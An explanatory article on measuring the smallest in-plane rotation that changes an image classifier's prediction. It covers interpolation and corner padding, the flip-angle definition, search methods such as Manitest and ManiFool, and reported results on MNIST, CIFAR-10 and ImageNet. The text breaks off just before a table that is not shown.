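# Rotating images until classifiers fail: measuring tolerance of rotation and what it says about robustness

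## What does it mean to rotate an image until a classifier's prediction changes?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat", "lorry" or the digit 7. It learns from a large collection of correctly labelled pictures, most of them upright or nearly so. A classifier that recognises a cat in an upright photograph may give a different answer when the photograph is tilted by a few degrees, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Rotating an image until the prediction changes measures how much tilt the classifier tolerates. A researcher turns the picture further and further from upright and records the angle at which the prediction first changes. This test is part of the study of robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those it learned from.

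### Pixels, scores and predictions

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness value in a greyscale image, or three values, for red, green and blue, in a colour image. A classifier takes the whole grid and returns a score for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) contains a simple example for handwritten digits. It uses ten separate scoring functions, each of which is meant to return 1 for its own digit and 0 for any other, and the largest of the ten values determines the prediction. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which compute their scores jointly but also predict the class with the highest score. The scores can therefore change a lot as an image rotates, but the prediction changes only when a different class has the highest score.

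Much of the research on rotation uses images from three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, white on black, at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its usual benchmark version has 1,000 categories. Researchers resize ImageNet pictures to suit the network. For example, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses 299 × 299 pixels.

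### Turning a grid of numbers

In-plane rotation turns the flat image about its centre. Unlike a change in the object's 3D pose (its orientation relative to the camera), it cannot reveal parts of the object that the photograph doesn't show, such as the far side of a car.

The geometry is short. If x and y give a point's position relative to the centre of the image, a rotation by the angle θ moves the point to

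x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

The four coefficients form the two-dimensional rotation matrix, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). This matrix rotates the image counter-clockwise if y increases upwards, but clockwise in software that numbers pixel rows from the top down.

Pixels sit at whole-number positions, but rotated points mostly do not. Moving every original pixel to its new place would leave some output pixels empty and give others several values. Software therefore works backwards. *Geometric Image Transformations*, in the documentation of the widely used image-processing library OpenCV, describes the method: for each output pixel, the program computes where in the original its value should come from. For example, if a picture is turned counter-clockwise by 30°, undoing the turn for the output pixel 10 steps right of the centre and 4 above it leads to the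 point (10.66, −1.54) in the original, which falls between four pixels.

The simplest remedy, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies the closest pixel, here the one at (11, −2). Bilinear interpolation instead blends the four surrounding pixels. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) gives each pixel the weight max(0, 1 − |Δx|) × max(0, 1 − |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical distances from the sampling point, so pixels a full step or more away in either direction have zero weight. In the example, the pixels at (10, −2), (11, −2), (10, −1) and (11, −1) contribute about 18%, 35%, 16% and 31% of the new value.

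Blending softens fine detail, so rotating a picture by 1° slightly changes its sharpness as well as its orientation. Only rotations by multiples of 90° avoid interpolation altogether. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (Marcos, Volpi and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about rotating the filters inside a network, and it applies equally to pictures. Because the softening accumulates with each rotation, a careful experimenter produces a 20° version by rotating the original once, rather than by rotating an already rotated copy further.

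### The empty corners

Rotating a square image inside a frame of the same size cuts off its corners and leaves four empty triangles that have to be filled. The triangles cover about 4% of the frame at 5°, 7% at 10° and 17% at 45°. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, illustrates the usual ways to fill them with a row of four pixels, a b c d. Constant padding extends the row on both sides with one fixed value, normally zero (black). Reflection padding mirrors the row at its edges, giving d c b a | a b c d | d c b a. A third option repeats the outermost pixel.

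Filling the corners with black is harmless on MNIST, because the background is already black. A beach photograph gains four dark wedges, or mirrored sand and sky with reflection padding, and these additions might change a classifier's prediction when the rotation alone would not. Rotation can also crop the image's original corners, which may have held something useful. To prevent this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black margin, which they call a "black canvas", before rotating it, so that no part of the original left the frame. Enlarging the frame also avoids cropping, and SciPy's documentation shows a 512 × 512 image growing to 724 × 724 at 45°. However, most classifiers expect a fixed input size, and shrinking the enlarged image to fit changes the object's size as well as its angle.

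Researchers often leave these choices to the software's defaults. By default, the *rotate* function in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, uses nearest-neighbour interpolation and keeps the frame at its original size. SciPy's function of the same name defaults to fitting smooth cubic curves through the pixels and enlarging the frame. Two researchers who both report a rotation of 10° may therefore have shown their classifiers noticeably different images.

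JPEG compression, which works on small square blocks, can also leave a faint grid aligned with the frame, and this grid tilts when the image is rotated. Woehrer (2026) reports in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* that the grid reveals the angle of rotated and cropped images, and that re-saving the rotated images suppresses the leak. Tilting the camera creates none of these artifacts, because the scene fills the corners and the sensor records every pixel directly. Digital rotation is still a convenient substitute, and a fairly good one at small angles.

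### Why rotate at all?

Whether an output should change when the picture turns depends on the task. A function is *invariant* to rotation if its output stays the same. For example, a program that reports whether an aerial photograph contains any cars should give the same answer whichever way the aircraft was flying. A function is *equivariant* if its output changes to match the rotation, so a program that marks the position of every car should return the same marks, turned along with the photograph. With f for the program, g for the rotation and x for the picture, Marcos and colleagues write the two conditions as f(g(x)) = f(x) and f(g(x)) = g(f(x)). They use *covariance* for outputs that change by a different rule from the picture, such as a compass heading that increases by 20° when the picture turns by 20°. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner,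 Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts that case as equivariance too, and this wider sense is more useful.

A classifier's prediction should stay the same when an image is rotated, at least where the category has nothing to do with orientation. Engineers sometimes write such invariances down as requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example that a classifier must still recognise a pedestrian who has moved to another part of the image, and it treats changes in snow, lighting and season the same way. Rotation is practical to test because a single number describes it. A tester can try every whole degree from −180 to 180, but not every way of altering the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour picture.

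Rotating an image usually leaves its correct label unchanged. As Lindner and colleagues put it, "a rotated image of a fish remains a fish". The same is true of small changes in brightness and a little noise, but rotation also exposes a weakness in measuring similarity pixel by pixel. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a slightly rotated image can look almost identical to the original to a person, even though the differences between corresponding pixels add up to a large change.

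Rotated images are also common outside the laboratory. Lindner and colleagues list microscopy, aerial imagery and the analysis of sketches and documents as settings where nobody can assume an image is upright. A tissue sample has no top, and a satellite image has one only by convention. *Rotation Equivariant Deforestation Segmentation and Driver Classification* (2021) calls it highly undesirable for a map of cleared forest to depend on the satellite's orientation. Handheld and vehicle-mounted cameras also tilt, but rarely by much, so a failure at 8° would matter more to a car maker than one at 140°.

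### The flip angle, and three questions it does not merge

The flip angle is the smallest in-plane rotation, in either direction, at which a classifier's prediction differs from its prediction on the unrotated image. If a classifier outputs "7" for an upright digit and keeps doing so until the digit has turned 31° to the left or 23° to the right, the flip angle is 23°. The flip angle depends on both the image and the classifier, so another picture of a 7 may flip much earlier, and another classifier may never flip on this one. The original prediction may also return at larger angles.

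A change in a classifier's prediction is different from an error, though the two are easy to confuse. Both also differ from a change in what the picture shows, as the imaginary cases below illustrate.

| Picture | Prediction upright | Prediction after turning | Does the prediction change? | Is the new prediction wrong? | Does the true label still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, turned 15° | cat | dog | yes | yes | yes |
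| Cat, turned 15° | dog | cat | yes | no | yes |
| Cat, turned 15° | dog | dog | no | yes | yes |
| Handwritten 6, turned 180° | 6 | 9 | yes | no, for anyone who reads a 9 | doubtful |

Finding a flip angle requires no labels, because each prediction is compared with the classifier's own first prediction. A classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer as the picture turns can therefore have a large flip angle. Accuracy on rotated pictures measures how often the classifier is right, but it requires correct labels. People have to judge whether a label still applies after rotation, and they may disagree, as with the upside-down 6.

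Research papers sometimes switch between these questions. Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example, an altered picture that fools a classifier, partly by a change in the output label, but they search for the rotation that makes the classifier do worst against the correct label. The two tests are equivalent when the classifier is right about the original image and rotation doesn't change the correct label, which is true for most small rotations of most photographs.

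### Pictures unlike the training pictures

Rotating every image in a test set changes the kind of data the classifier receives. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, defines a *distribution shift* as a difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Data from a distribution other than the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. For example, a Chinese traffic sign is OOD for a detector trained only on European signs.

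*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of each class changes, and in concept shift, the relation itself changes. Rotation is a covariate shift as long as the original label remains correct. Turning the 6s in a test set upside down but keeping the label "6" is partly a concept shift, because shapes that were labeled "9" are now labeled "6".

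A classifier's failure on an OOD image still matters if the system is meant to handle that image. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the data that a model has learned to handle from the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which its makers intend the whole system to work. Their example is a rare traffic sign that the system is supposed to recognize but the model hasn't learned because it had too few training images. The same could be true of a common sign tilted by a bent post. They also mention camera mountings that degrade with use, so a distribution shift can arise long after testing.

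Safety researchers worry about distribution shift because a system can fail without any sign of failure. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and did very poorly on noisy ones, often while remaining highly confident in their mistakes. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor reviews it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes how a model from one hospital can perform badly on scans from another because the equipment, patients or imaging protocol differ. Amodei and colleagues want systems that often perform well on new data and can detect when they are performing badly. Detection matters most where one learned component checks another. For example, a robot that moves only when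 its vision system reports a clear path will still move if that system wrongly reports one in an unfamiliar view.

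## How is the smallest prediction-changing rotation measured?

Different search methods can find different flip angles for the same image and classifier, so the flip angle needs a definition that does not depend on the search method.

### A formal definition

Write f(x) for the class that a classifier f predicts for an image x, and R_θ x for the image after an in-plane rotation by θ. The flip angle is

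φ(x) = min { |θ| : f(R_θ x) ≠ f(x) }

where θ runs from −180° to 180°. R_θ includes the software's interpolation and corner filling, so the same photograph can have one flip angle in PyTorch and another in SciPy. A technicality arises if the prediction holds at exactly 13° and changes at every angle just above it. No smallest failing angle then exists, and mathematicians would write inf (the greatest lower bound) instead of min, which gives 13°. The problem never comes up with a finite list of angles.

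The rotation needed to change a prediction depends partly on how far the winning class led in the unrotated image. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", its second choice. The difference, 3, is the margin. If a rotation lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1, "cat" still wins by 7 to 6. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the general rule that an alteration can change a prediction only if the margin is no larger than the change in the winner's score plus the largest change in any other score. This holds for every classifier, because another class can overtake the winner only if their two scores together move by at least the margin. So if rotation never changes any score by more than 0.1 per degree, the prediction for an image with a margin of 3 cannot change before 15°. Some methods for proving lower bounds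 on the smallest prediction-changing angle rely on limits of this kind.

### Images that never flip, and images that start wrong

Some images keep their prediction at every angle. Kanbak (2017) mentions a picture of a circle, which looks the same however far it turns about its centre, in the master's thesis *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations*. An ordinary photograph can also keep its prediction, either because the classifier tolerates rotation well or because it assigns nearly every image the same label. For any such image, the set of failing angles is empty, and the natural convention is φ(x) = ∞.

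A single infinite value makes the average flip angle infinite, so the median, or the share of images that flip before a given angle, is a better summary. If a search stops at 30°, an image that has not flipped has a flip angle above 30°, and recording it as 30° would make the classifier look less tolerant than it is.

An image that the classifier gets wrong when upright still has a flip angle, but the flip may correct the mistake. A tutorial for Captum, an open-source toolkit for examining PyTorch models, shows how common this can be. Its code rotates about 500 CIFAR-10 pictures by 100 random angles each, up to 30° either way, and runs a small network on them. The network classified 57% of the pictures correctly when upright and 88% correctly in at least one of the random rotations, so at least 30% were wrong upright but right at some tilt. A study of errors should either leave such pictures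 out or give them a failure angle of 0°, since the classifier gets them wrong before any rotation.

### From flip angles to worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy over the range from −t to t, written W(t), is the share of images that a classifier gets right at every angle in the range. It equals the share of images that start out correct and have a flip angle above t:

W(t) = share of images with f(x) = y and φ(x) > t

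where y is the correct label. To see why, suppose first that the classifier is right about an image at every angle in the range. It is then right at 0°, which lies in the range, and it predicts y throughout, so no angle in the range changes the prediction and φ(x) > t. Now suppose that the classifier is right at 0° and φ(x) > t. Its prediction at every angle in the range is the same as at 0°, namely y, so it is right throughout. The identity assumes that y remains the correct label as the picture turns, and that both quantities come from the same list of angles.

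The curve of W(t) gives the full distribution of flip angles among images that are classified correctly before rotation. If W(10°) is 80% and W(20°) is 65%, then 15% of all images start out correct and flip at an angle above 10° but no greater than 20°. The curve never rises, because widening the range of rotations can add failures but not remove them.

Accuracy at the single angle t can't be lower than W(t), since an image classified correctly at every angle in the range is classified correctly at t. It can be higher because an image may be misclassified elsewhere in the range but correctly classified at t. For example, the prediction may become wrong at 18° and correct again by 30°, or be wrong at 0° and correct at 30°. Unlike W(t), accuracy at single angles can therefore rise as t grows, and it makes a classifier look more dependable than it would be in a vehicle whose camera might sit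 at any angle in the range.

Such differences can be large. In the same Captum tutorial, the small network averaged 49% accuracy over the random turns, only 8 percentage points below its accuracy on upright pictures. But it was right on all 100 turns for just 7.5% of the pictures.

Angles read off an accuracy curve also contain sampling noise. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) reports an example from the classification of 3D point clouds. In an early version of the experiment, which used 30 samples, one network seemed to fall behind another only beyond a certain angle, between 10° and 110° depending on the axis of rotation. With 30 samples, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. When the researchers used 300, the network was behind at every angle, including 0°, so the apparent thresholds disappeared. A claim that an image classifier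 "fails at 15°" may be unreliable for the same reason if it is based on a few dozen pictures.

### Searching through the angles

An invented example shows how the search affects the result. Suppose a tester works in whole degrees and the prediction is unchanged from −12° to 17°, changed from 18° to 21°, unchanged again from 22° to 35°, and changed at every angle beyond. The flip angle is 13°, because the prediction first changes at −13°. Four reasonable searches give four different answers:

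| Search | Angles tried | Angle returned |
|---|---|---|
| Outwards in both directions, 1° steps | ±1°, ±2°, and so on to ±13° | 13° |
| Outwards in the positive direction only, 1° steps | 1°, 2°, and so on to 18° | 18° |
| Outwards in both directions, 10° steps | ±10°, ±20° | 20° |
| Bisection between 0° and 60° | 30°, 45°, 37°, 33°, 35°, 36° | 36° |

Bisection halves the interval at each step. It tests 30° first and, because the prediction is unchanged there, searches only larger angles, so it never tests 18°. This works if a prediction, once changed, stays changed at all larger angles. Real photographs often break this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which an image is misclassified can have gaps between them. Bisection needs only six predictions here, but the boundary it finds between success and failure may not be the one at the smallest angle.

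All of these shortcuts leave out some angles, which can raise the measured flip angle and worst-case accuracy but never lower them. The reported values are therefore upper limits on the true ones, and the limits are tighter when the steps between angles are small.

Captum includes a function that searches for the smallest value of any one setting that causes a misclassification, and its documentation uses the angle of rotation as an example. The function tries values in order by default and offers bisection as an option. With a step of 1°, its bisection code would try exactly the six angles in the last row of the table. Because the function looks for the smallest value, not the smallest turn, an ordinary search that starts at −60° will return −60° if the classifier fails there. To find the smallest turn, a tester can search from 0° twice, reversing the direction of rotation the second time.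 If nothing fails, the function returns "None", which a careful tester records as "above the largest angle tried".

Robustness software from the Chinese technology company Baidu (2019) includes a more specialised tool, which rotates an image until the classifier gets it wrong. By default it tries up to 1,000 angles, 500 in each direction, in steps of 0.36°. In each direction, it stops at the first failure and records the last angle the classifier got right. Both tools compare predictions with a label that the user supplies. To measure flip angles in the strict sense, the user can supply the classifier's own prediction on the upright image as the label.

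A tester can also draw angles at random. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) does this for the pose of 3D computer models of familiar objects. The researchers sampled 100 new values of one setting, such as rotation about a vertical axis, while holding the others fixed, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The smallest such rotation was 8.02°. Random draws leave uneven gaps between angles, so the true minimum for the same object may have been lower.

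### Can the steps ever be small enough?

Testing a rotation every 0.36° still leaves infinitely many angles untested. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noticed that the number of different images can be finite. If the software rounds each rotated pixel to the nearest position on the grid, tiny changes of angle usually produce an identical image. Each pixel moves along a circle as the angle grows, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The researchers first computed all the angles at which this happens, then tested one angle for each distinct image.

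For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and rotations of at most 2° either way, the list has up to 95,496 entries, and its length grows with the square of the number of pixels. Checking one image against VGG-19, a large network of the time, took about 12 minutes on average on a laptop. If the prediction stays the same for every entry, this proves that the image's flip angle is above 2°. Pei and colleagues also define a looser test, in which the prediction on the rotated picture may be any of the classifier's top k choices for the upright one. The flip angle corresponds to the strict case, k = 1.

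The argument depends on the rounding, because bilinear interpolation changes pixel values gradually, and therefore at many more angles. Baidu's tool has a "verify" mode that tests one angle between each pair of neighbouring critical angles, but it rotates the pictures with OpenCV's default setting, which is bilinear. If the prediction doesn't change at any tested angle, that is good evidence of stability but not a proof.

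### Measuring the change in the picture

Degrees are a natural unit for rotation alone. They can't measure the smallest *combination* of rotation, shift and zoom that fools a classifier, because there is no fixed way to convert between degrees and pixels. Kanbak gives the example of a 90° rotation and a 50-pixel shift, whose numbers can't be meaningfully compared. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed measuring how much the picture changes instead.

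The method treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel, so an MNIST digit is a point in 784 dimensions. Gradually rotating the digit moves the point along a curve that returns to its start after 360°. Combining rotation with zooming produces a two-dimensional surface, and adding horizontal and vertical shifts produces a four-dimensional one. Mathematicians call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold, and every point on it is a transformed version of the original image.

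Fawzi and Frossard measured the change to a picture as distance along the manifold, adding up the small changes between one transformed picture and the next. The shortest such route is a geodesic, like the shortest route between two cities over the surface of the Earth. They did not use straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two pictures' pixels, because it stops growing once a white shape no longer overlaps its old position. In their example, one copy of a shape has moved up slightly and another has turned and moved a long way. Neither overlaps the original, so both are equally far from it in a straight line.

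For a transformation τ of an image I, let d(τ) be the length of the shortest route along the manifold from I to its transformed version I_τ. The geodesic score of the classifier f on the image is

score(I) = min { d(τ) / ‖I‖ : f(I_τ) ≠ f(I) }

where ‖I‖, the norm of the image, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The formula has the same form as the definition of the flip angle, with the size of the turn replaced by the relative change in the picture. The score of a whole classifier is the average over many images, and a higher score means more tolerance.

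With rotation as the only transformation, the route has a single parameter, and its length is an integral:

d(θ) = ∫ ‖∂I_s/∂s‖ ds, for s from 0 to |θ|

The expression inside the integral is the rate at which the picture changes as it turns. Apart from the effects of interpolation and cropping, this rate is the same at every angle, because turning a picture also turns its pattern of changes without making it stronger or weaker. The score therefore simplifies to the flip angle in radians times the picture's relative rate of change, ‖∂I/∂θ‖ / ‖I‖. The rate is high for pictures with fine detail far from the centre, where points move furthest, and zero for a centred disc.

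Degrees and geodesic scores can therefore rank images in opposite orders. Suppose that a detailed picture changes at a relative rate of 1.8 per radian and flips at 20°, or 0.349 radians. Its score is 1.8 × 0.349 = 0.63. A smooth picture that changes at 0.6 per radian and flips at 45°, or 0.785 radians, scores 0.6 × 0.785 = 0.47. The classifier tolerates more than twice the tilt on the smooth picture, yet the detailed picture has the higher score. An engineer worried that a camera might slip by 25° needs the angle in degrees, which shows that only the detailed picture would fail. The geodesic score is more useful for comparing rotations with shifts or zooms. Engstrom and colleagues found it harder to interpret than a plain range of angles and shifts, which is a fair criticism for rotation alone.

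### How Manitest finds the minimum

Manitest lays a regular grid over the possible transformations. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for the zoom factor and π/20 radians for rotation. Manitest then searches the grid outwards from the unaltered picture with an algorithm called Fast Marching, which resembles the way a route planner finds the shortest path through a road network. The distance starts at zero for the unaltered picture and infinity for every other grid point. At each step, the algorithm picks the closest grid point whose distance is not yet fixed, fixes that distance and gives the transformed picture to the classifier. If the prediction has changed, the search ends and the score is that point's distance divided by the norm. Otherwise, the algorithm updates the distances of the neighbouring grid points and continues. Unlike an ordinary route planner,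 it can also cut across the triangles between grid points, so its distances depend less on the direction of the grid lines.

The program visits points in order of distance, so the first failure it finds is the nearest one on the grid. The researchers limited each search to 50,000 steps to guarantee that it would end, but every search in their experiments found a failure before reaching the limit. The method's main weakness is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, so it suits combinations of a few transformations at most.

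A step of π/20 radians is 9°, which is coarse. With rotation alone, Fast Marching amounts to trying ±9°, ±18° and so on, so in the invented example above it would return 18° instead of 13°. A classifier that first fails at 2° and is still wrong at 9° would get the same result as one that first fails at 9°.

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier that separates classes with a boundary in the space of images. The boundary is flat in the linear SVM and curved in the one that uses a radial basis function (RBF). The third classifier was a small convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters across the image. The fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters chosen for their stability under small deformations.

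| Classifier | Test error | Score: shifts | Score: zoom and rotation | Score: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SVM with RBF | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering transform | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The convolutional network and the scattering transform made almost equally few errors on upright digits, but the scattering transform tolerated shifts better. Accuracy on ordinary test images therefore does not determine tolerance. The researchers did not test rotation alone, so the table has no column for it. Allowing more kinds of transformation cannot increase the size of the smallest one that changes the prediction, so a score for rotation alone would be at least as high as the score for zoom and rotation.

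The researchers added altered copies of the digits to the training set, with random shifts of up to 3 pixels, zoom factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11°). The RBF classifier has no built-in tolerance of these changes, but training on the copies raised its score for all three transformations together by around 50%, above the score of the convolutional network trained without them.

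On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers, whose test errors were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. The scores rose with each added layer, and the third layer raised them strongly even though it reduced the error by only 2.3 percentage points. Even for the three-layer network, a combination of shift, rotation and zoom that a person would hardly notice changed the prediction for a typical picture.

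The CIFAR-10 scores were generally much smaller than the MNIST scores, which the researchers took to mean that tolerance is harder to achieve on photographs. Part of the difference may come from dividing by the image's norm. A white digit on black has a small norm because few of its pixels are bright, so the same rotation produces a larger relative change than it would in a photograph with a bright background. The experiments also filled the empty corners with black, which may have caused some of the CIFAR-10 prediction changes.

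### ManiFool: following the gradient

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, kept the geodesic score but replaced the exhaustive grid search with a faster method, ManiFool. ManiFool finds the small transformation that would most weaken the current prediction, applies it and repeats.

Consider one rival class, and let g(x) be the score of the original class minus the score of the rival. The gradient ∇g lists how much g would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Moving against the gradient lowers g fastest, but it alters pixels individually and would produce a noisy picture instead of a rotated one. ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which small transformations can move the picture. If rotation is the only transformation, a single direction remains, ∂x/∂θ, and the projected step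 is

u = −(∂x/∂θ · ∇g) / ‖∂x/∂θ‖²

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The sign of u tells the program which way to turn the picture.

A straight step along a tangent leaves the manifold because the manifold is curved. ManiFool corrects this with a retraction, a rule that converts the step back into a genuine transformation. For rotation alone, the retraction turns the picture by the angle of the step. ManiFool repeats the projection and the retraction until the prediction changes, then combines the small transformations into one. It adjusts the size of each step and carries over some momentum from the previous one, which makes it less likely to get stuck. It runs the procedure once for each of the most probable rival classes and keeps the transformation with the lowest geodesic score.

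Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits and a small convolutional network. Both methods search for a minimum, so a lower score is better. For rotation combined with shifts, ManiFool's average score was 1.40, about 5% higher than Manitest's 1.33, but it took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 23.9. When zoom was added, the scores were almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25, and ManiFool was more than nine times as fast. For shifts alone, ManiFool was barely faster, at 2.6 seconds against 2.7, and its score was 9% higher.

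Manitest was too slow for large networks, so ManiFool's accuracy on them remained untested. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool came close to the true minimum, because gradient searches performed poorly in their experiments with rotations and shifts. In the invented example, if the gradient at 0° points in the positive direction, the search could at best stop at 18° and would miss the closer failure at −13°. For rotation alone, neither ManiFool nor Manitest has much advantage over a plain scan, which covers the full circle in steps of 1° with only 360 predictions.

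Kanbak and colleagues then applied ManiFool to well-known ImageNet networks, using 5,000 pictures. Within each family of networks, ResNet or VGG, deeper versions had higher scores. Neither depth nor size alone explained the scores across families. VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-18, which has two more layers, but lower than ResNet-50, which has fewer parameters (adjustable numbers). The ranking changed when the researchers applied random transformations instead of searching for the worst one, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better than the VGG networks.

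All of these scores show how the methods behaved on older networks, and they don't indicate how much rotation classifiers in use in 2026 can tolerate. AlexNet, one of the ImageNet networks compared, dates from 2012. The three-layer CIFAR-10 network in the Manitest experiments made roughly three times as many errors on upright pictures as the ResNet that Engstrom and colleagues tested two years later.

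### Training on the failures

The failures a search finds can also be used as training examples. Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for up to five more passes through the data, using pictures that ManiFool had altered until the prediction changed. The alterations were affine, so they could include stretching and slanting as well as rotation, shifts and zoom. One pass raised the network's average score from 1.13 to 1.78. The score was 1.55 after a pass with random alterations of similar strength, and 1.10 after a pass with the original pictures. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell by 0.6%.

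ManiFool both produced the training pictures and measured the improvement, so the network might only have become harder for ManiFool to search. The results on random alterations, which involve no search, are evidence against this explanation, because the rate of changed predictions fell by more than 20% at a geodesic score of 2.5. The comparison with random training is also fairly convincing, because the researchers matched the strength of the random alterations to the median strength of ManiFool's.

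Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, adapted the idea to medical images. Once the prediction has changed, their program steps back slightly, so that each training picture lies just on the correct side of the boundary. It then mixes these pictures in equal numbers with the originals. On photographs of skin lesions in ten classes, a ResNet trained this way reached an accuracy of 81.3% on unaltered test images, compared with 78.6% after training with random rotations and mirror images. On randomly altered test images the gap was wider, 79.0% against 69.6%. Part of that wider gap may arise because the test alterations were affine and so could slant or stretch a picture, which random rotations and mirror images do not do. On mammograms the gain on unaltered images was smaller,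 84.3% against 82.5% for the same type of network.

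## How far can images be rotated before classifiers fail?

A typical ImageNet classifier loses only a percentage point or two of accuracy when every picture is tilted by the same 5° or 10°. It loses much more when a tester picks the worst angle for each picture. Engstrom and colleagues searched within 30° of upright and, depending on the dataset, found an angle that caused a misclassification for 29% to 73% of the pictures their networks had classified correctly before rotation.

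### Up to 30° in either direction

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50) on ImageNet. All three had standard training, which includes no rotated images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, standard training does include random crops, so those two networks had some practice with off-centre objects.

The researchers rotated each test picture to 31 angles, every 2° from −30° to 30°, and filled the empty corners with black. A picture counted toward worst-case accuracy only if the network classified it correctly at all 31 angles. For random-rotation accuracy, they rotated each picture to one random angle in the same range.

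| Dataset | Accuracy upright | Random angle within ±30° | Worst case within ±30° | Initially correct pictures that fail somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 73% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 41% |

The last column converts worst-case accuracy into flip angles. On ImageNet, 59% of the initially correct pictures (45.0 divided by 76.0) have a measured flip angle above 30°, and the other 41% flip within the tested range. The median flip angle of initially correct CIFAR-10 pictures must be below 30°, because nearly three quarters of them flip by then. On the other two datasets, more than half of the initially correct pictures stayed correct at every tested angle. The differences between datasets are hard to interpret because each had its own network and picture size.

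The percentages in the last column are lower bounds, because a picture that fails only between two tested angles counts as stable. The test could miss more of these failures on ImageNet than on MNIST, because a 2° step moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 5 pixels in a 299 × 299 photograph but by only half a pixel in an MNIST digit.

Random-rotation accuracy is much higher than worst-case accuracy because most pictures that are misclassified at some angle are still classified correctly at many others. Random-rotation accuracy is the average, over all pictures, of the share of angles at which the network is right. On MNIST, the network classifies 71.0% of the digits correctly at every angle, and these contribute 71.0 points to the average of 95.7. The other 24.7 points come from the remaining 29.0% of digits, so the network is right about those at roughly 85% of angles. The same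 calculation gives 67% for CIFAR-10 and 42% for ImageNet, where the group includes many pictures that the network already got wrong upright. Testing each MNIST digit at a single random angle would therefore miss most of the digits that have a failing angle.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the results at every tested angle for 50 random ImageNet pictures, and the errors often formed separate bands with correct answers in between.

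### Adding small shifts

Tilting a camera often moves the object off-centre too, so Engstrom and colleagues combined rotation with shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They tested all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. Worst-case accuracy over these combinations was 26.0% on MNIST, 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on ImageNet.

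On MNIST, combining rotations with shifts causes far more errors than either change alone. The network classified 71.0% of the digits correctly at every angle and 89.8% correctly at every shift. Since it classified 99.3% correctly to begin with, at least 71.0 + 89.8 − 99.3 = 61.5% must have passed both tests separately. Only 26.0% passed the combined test, so at least 35% of all digits passed every rotation alone and every shift alone but failed under some combination of the two. A flip angle measured on a centred digit can therefore overstate how much rotation the classifier would tolerate in practice.

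The researchers also compared three ways of searching the combined transformations for failures. The first was the full grid. The second tried ten random combinations per picture and kept the one on which the network did worst. The third, a gradient search, started from a random combination and took 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range, adjusting the angle and the shifts in the direction that most increased the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

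The table shows the accuracy remaining after each search, so lower accuracy means a more effective search. The first row, which tries a single random combination, is a useful baseline.

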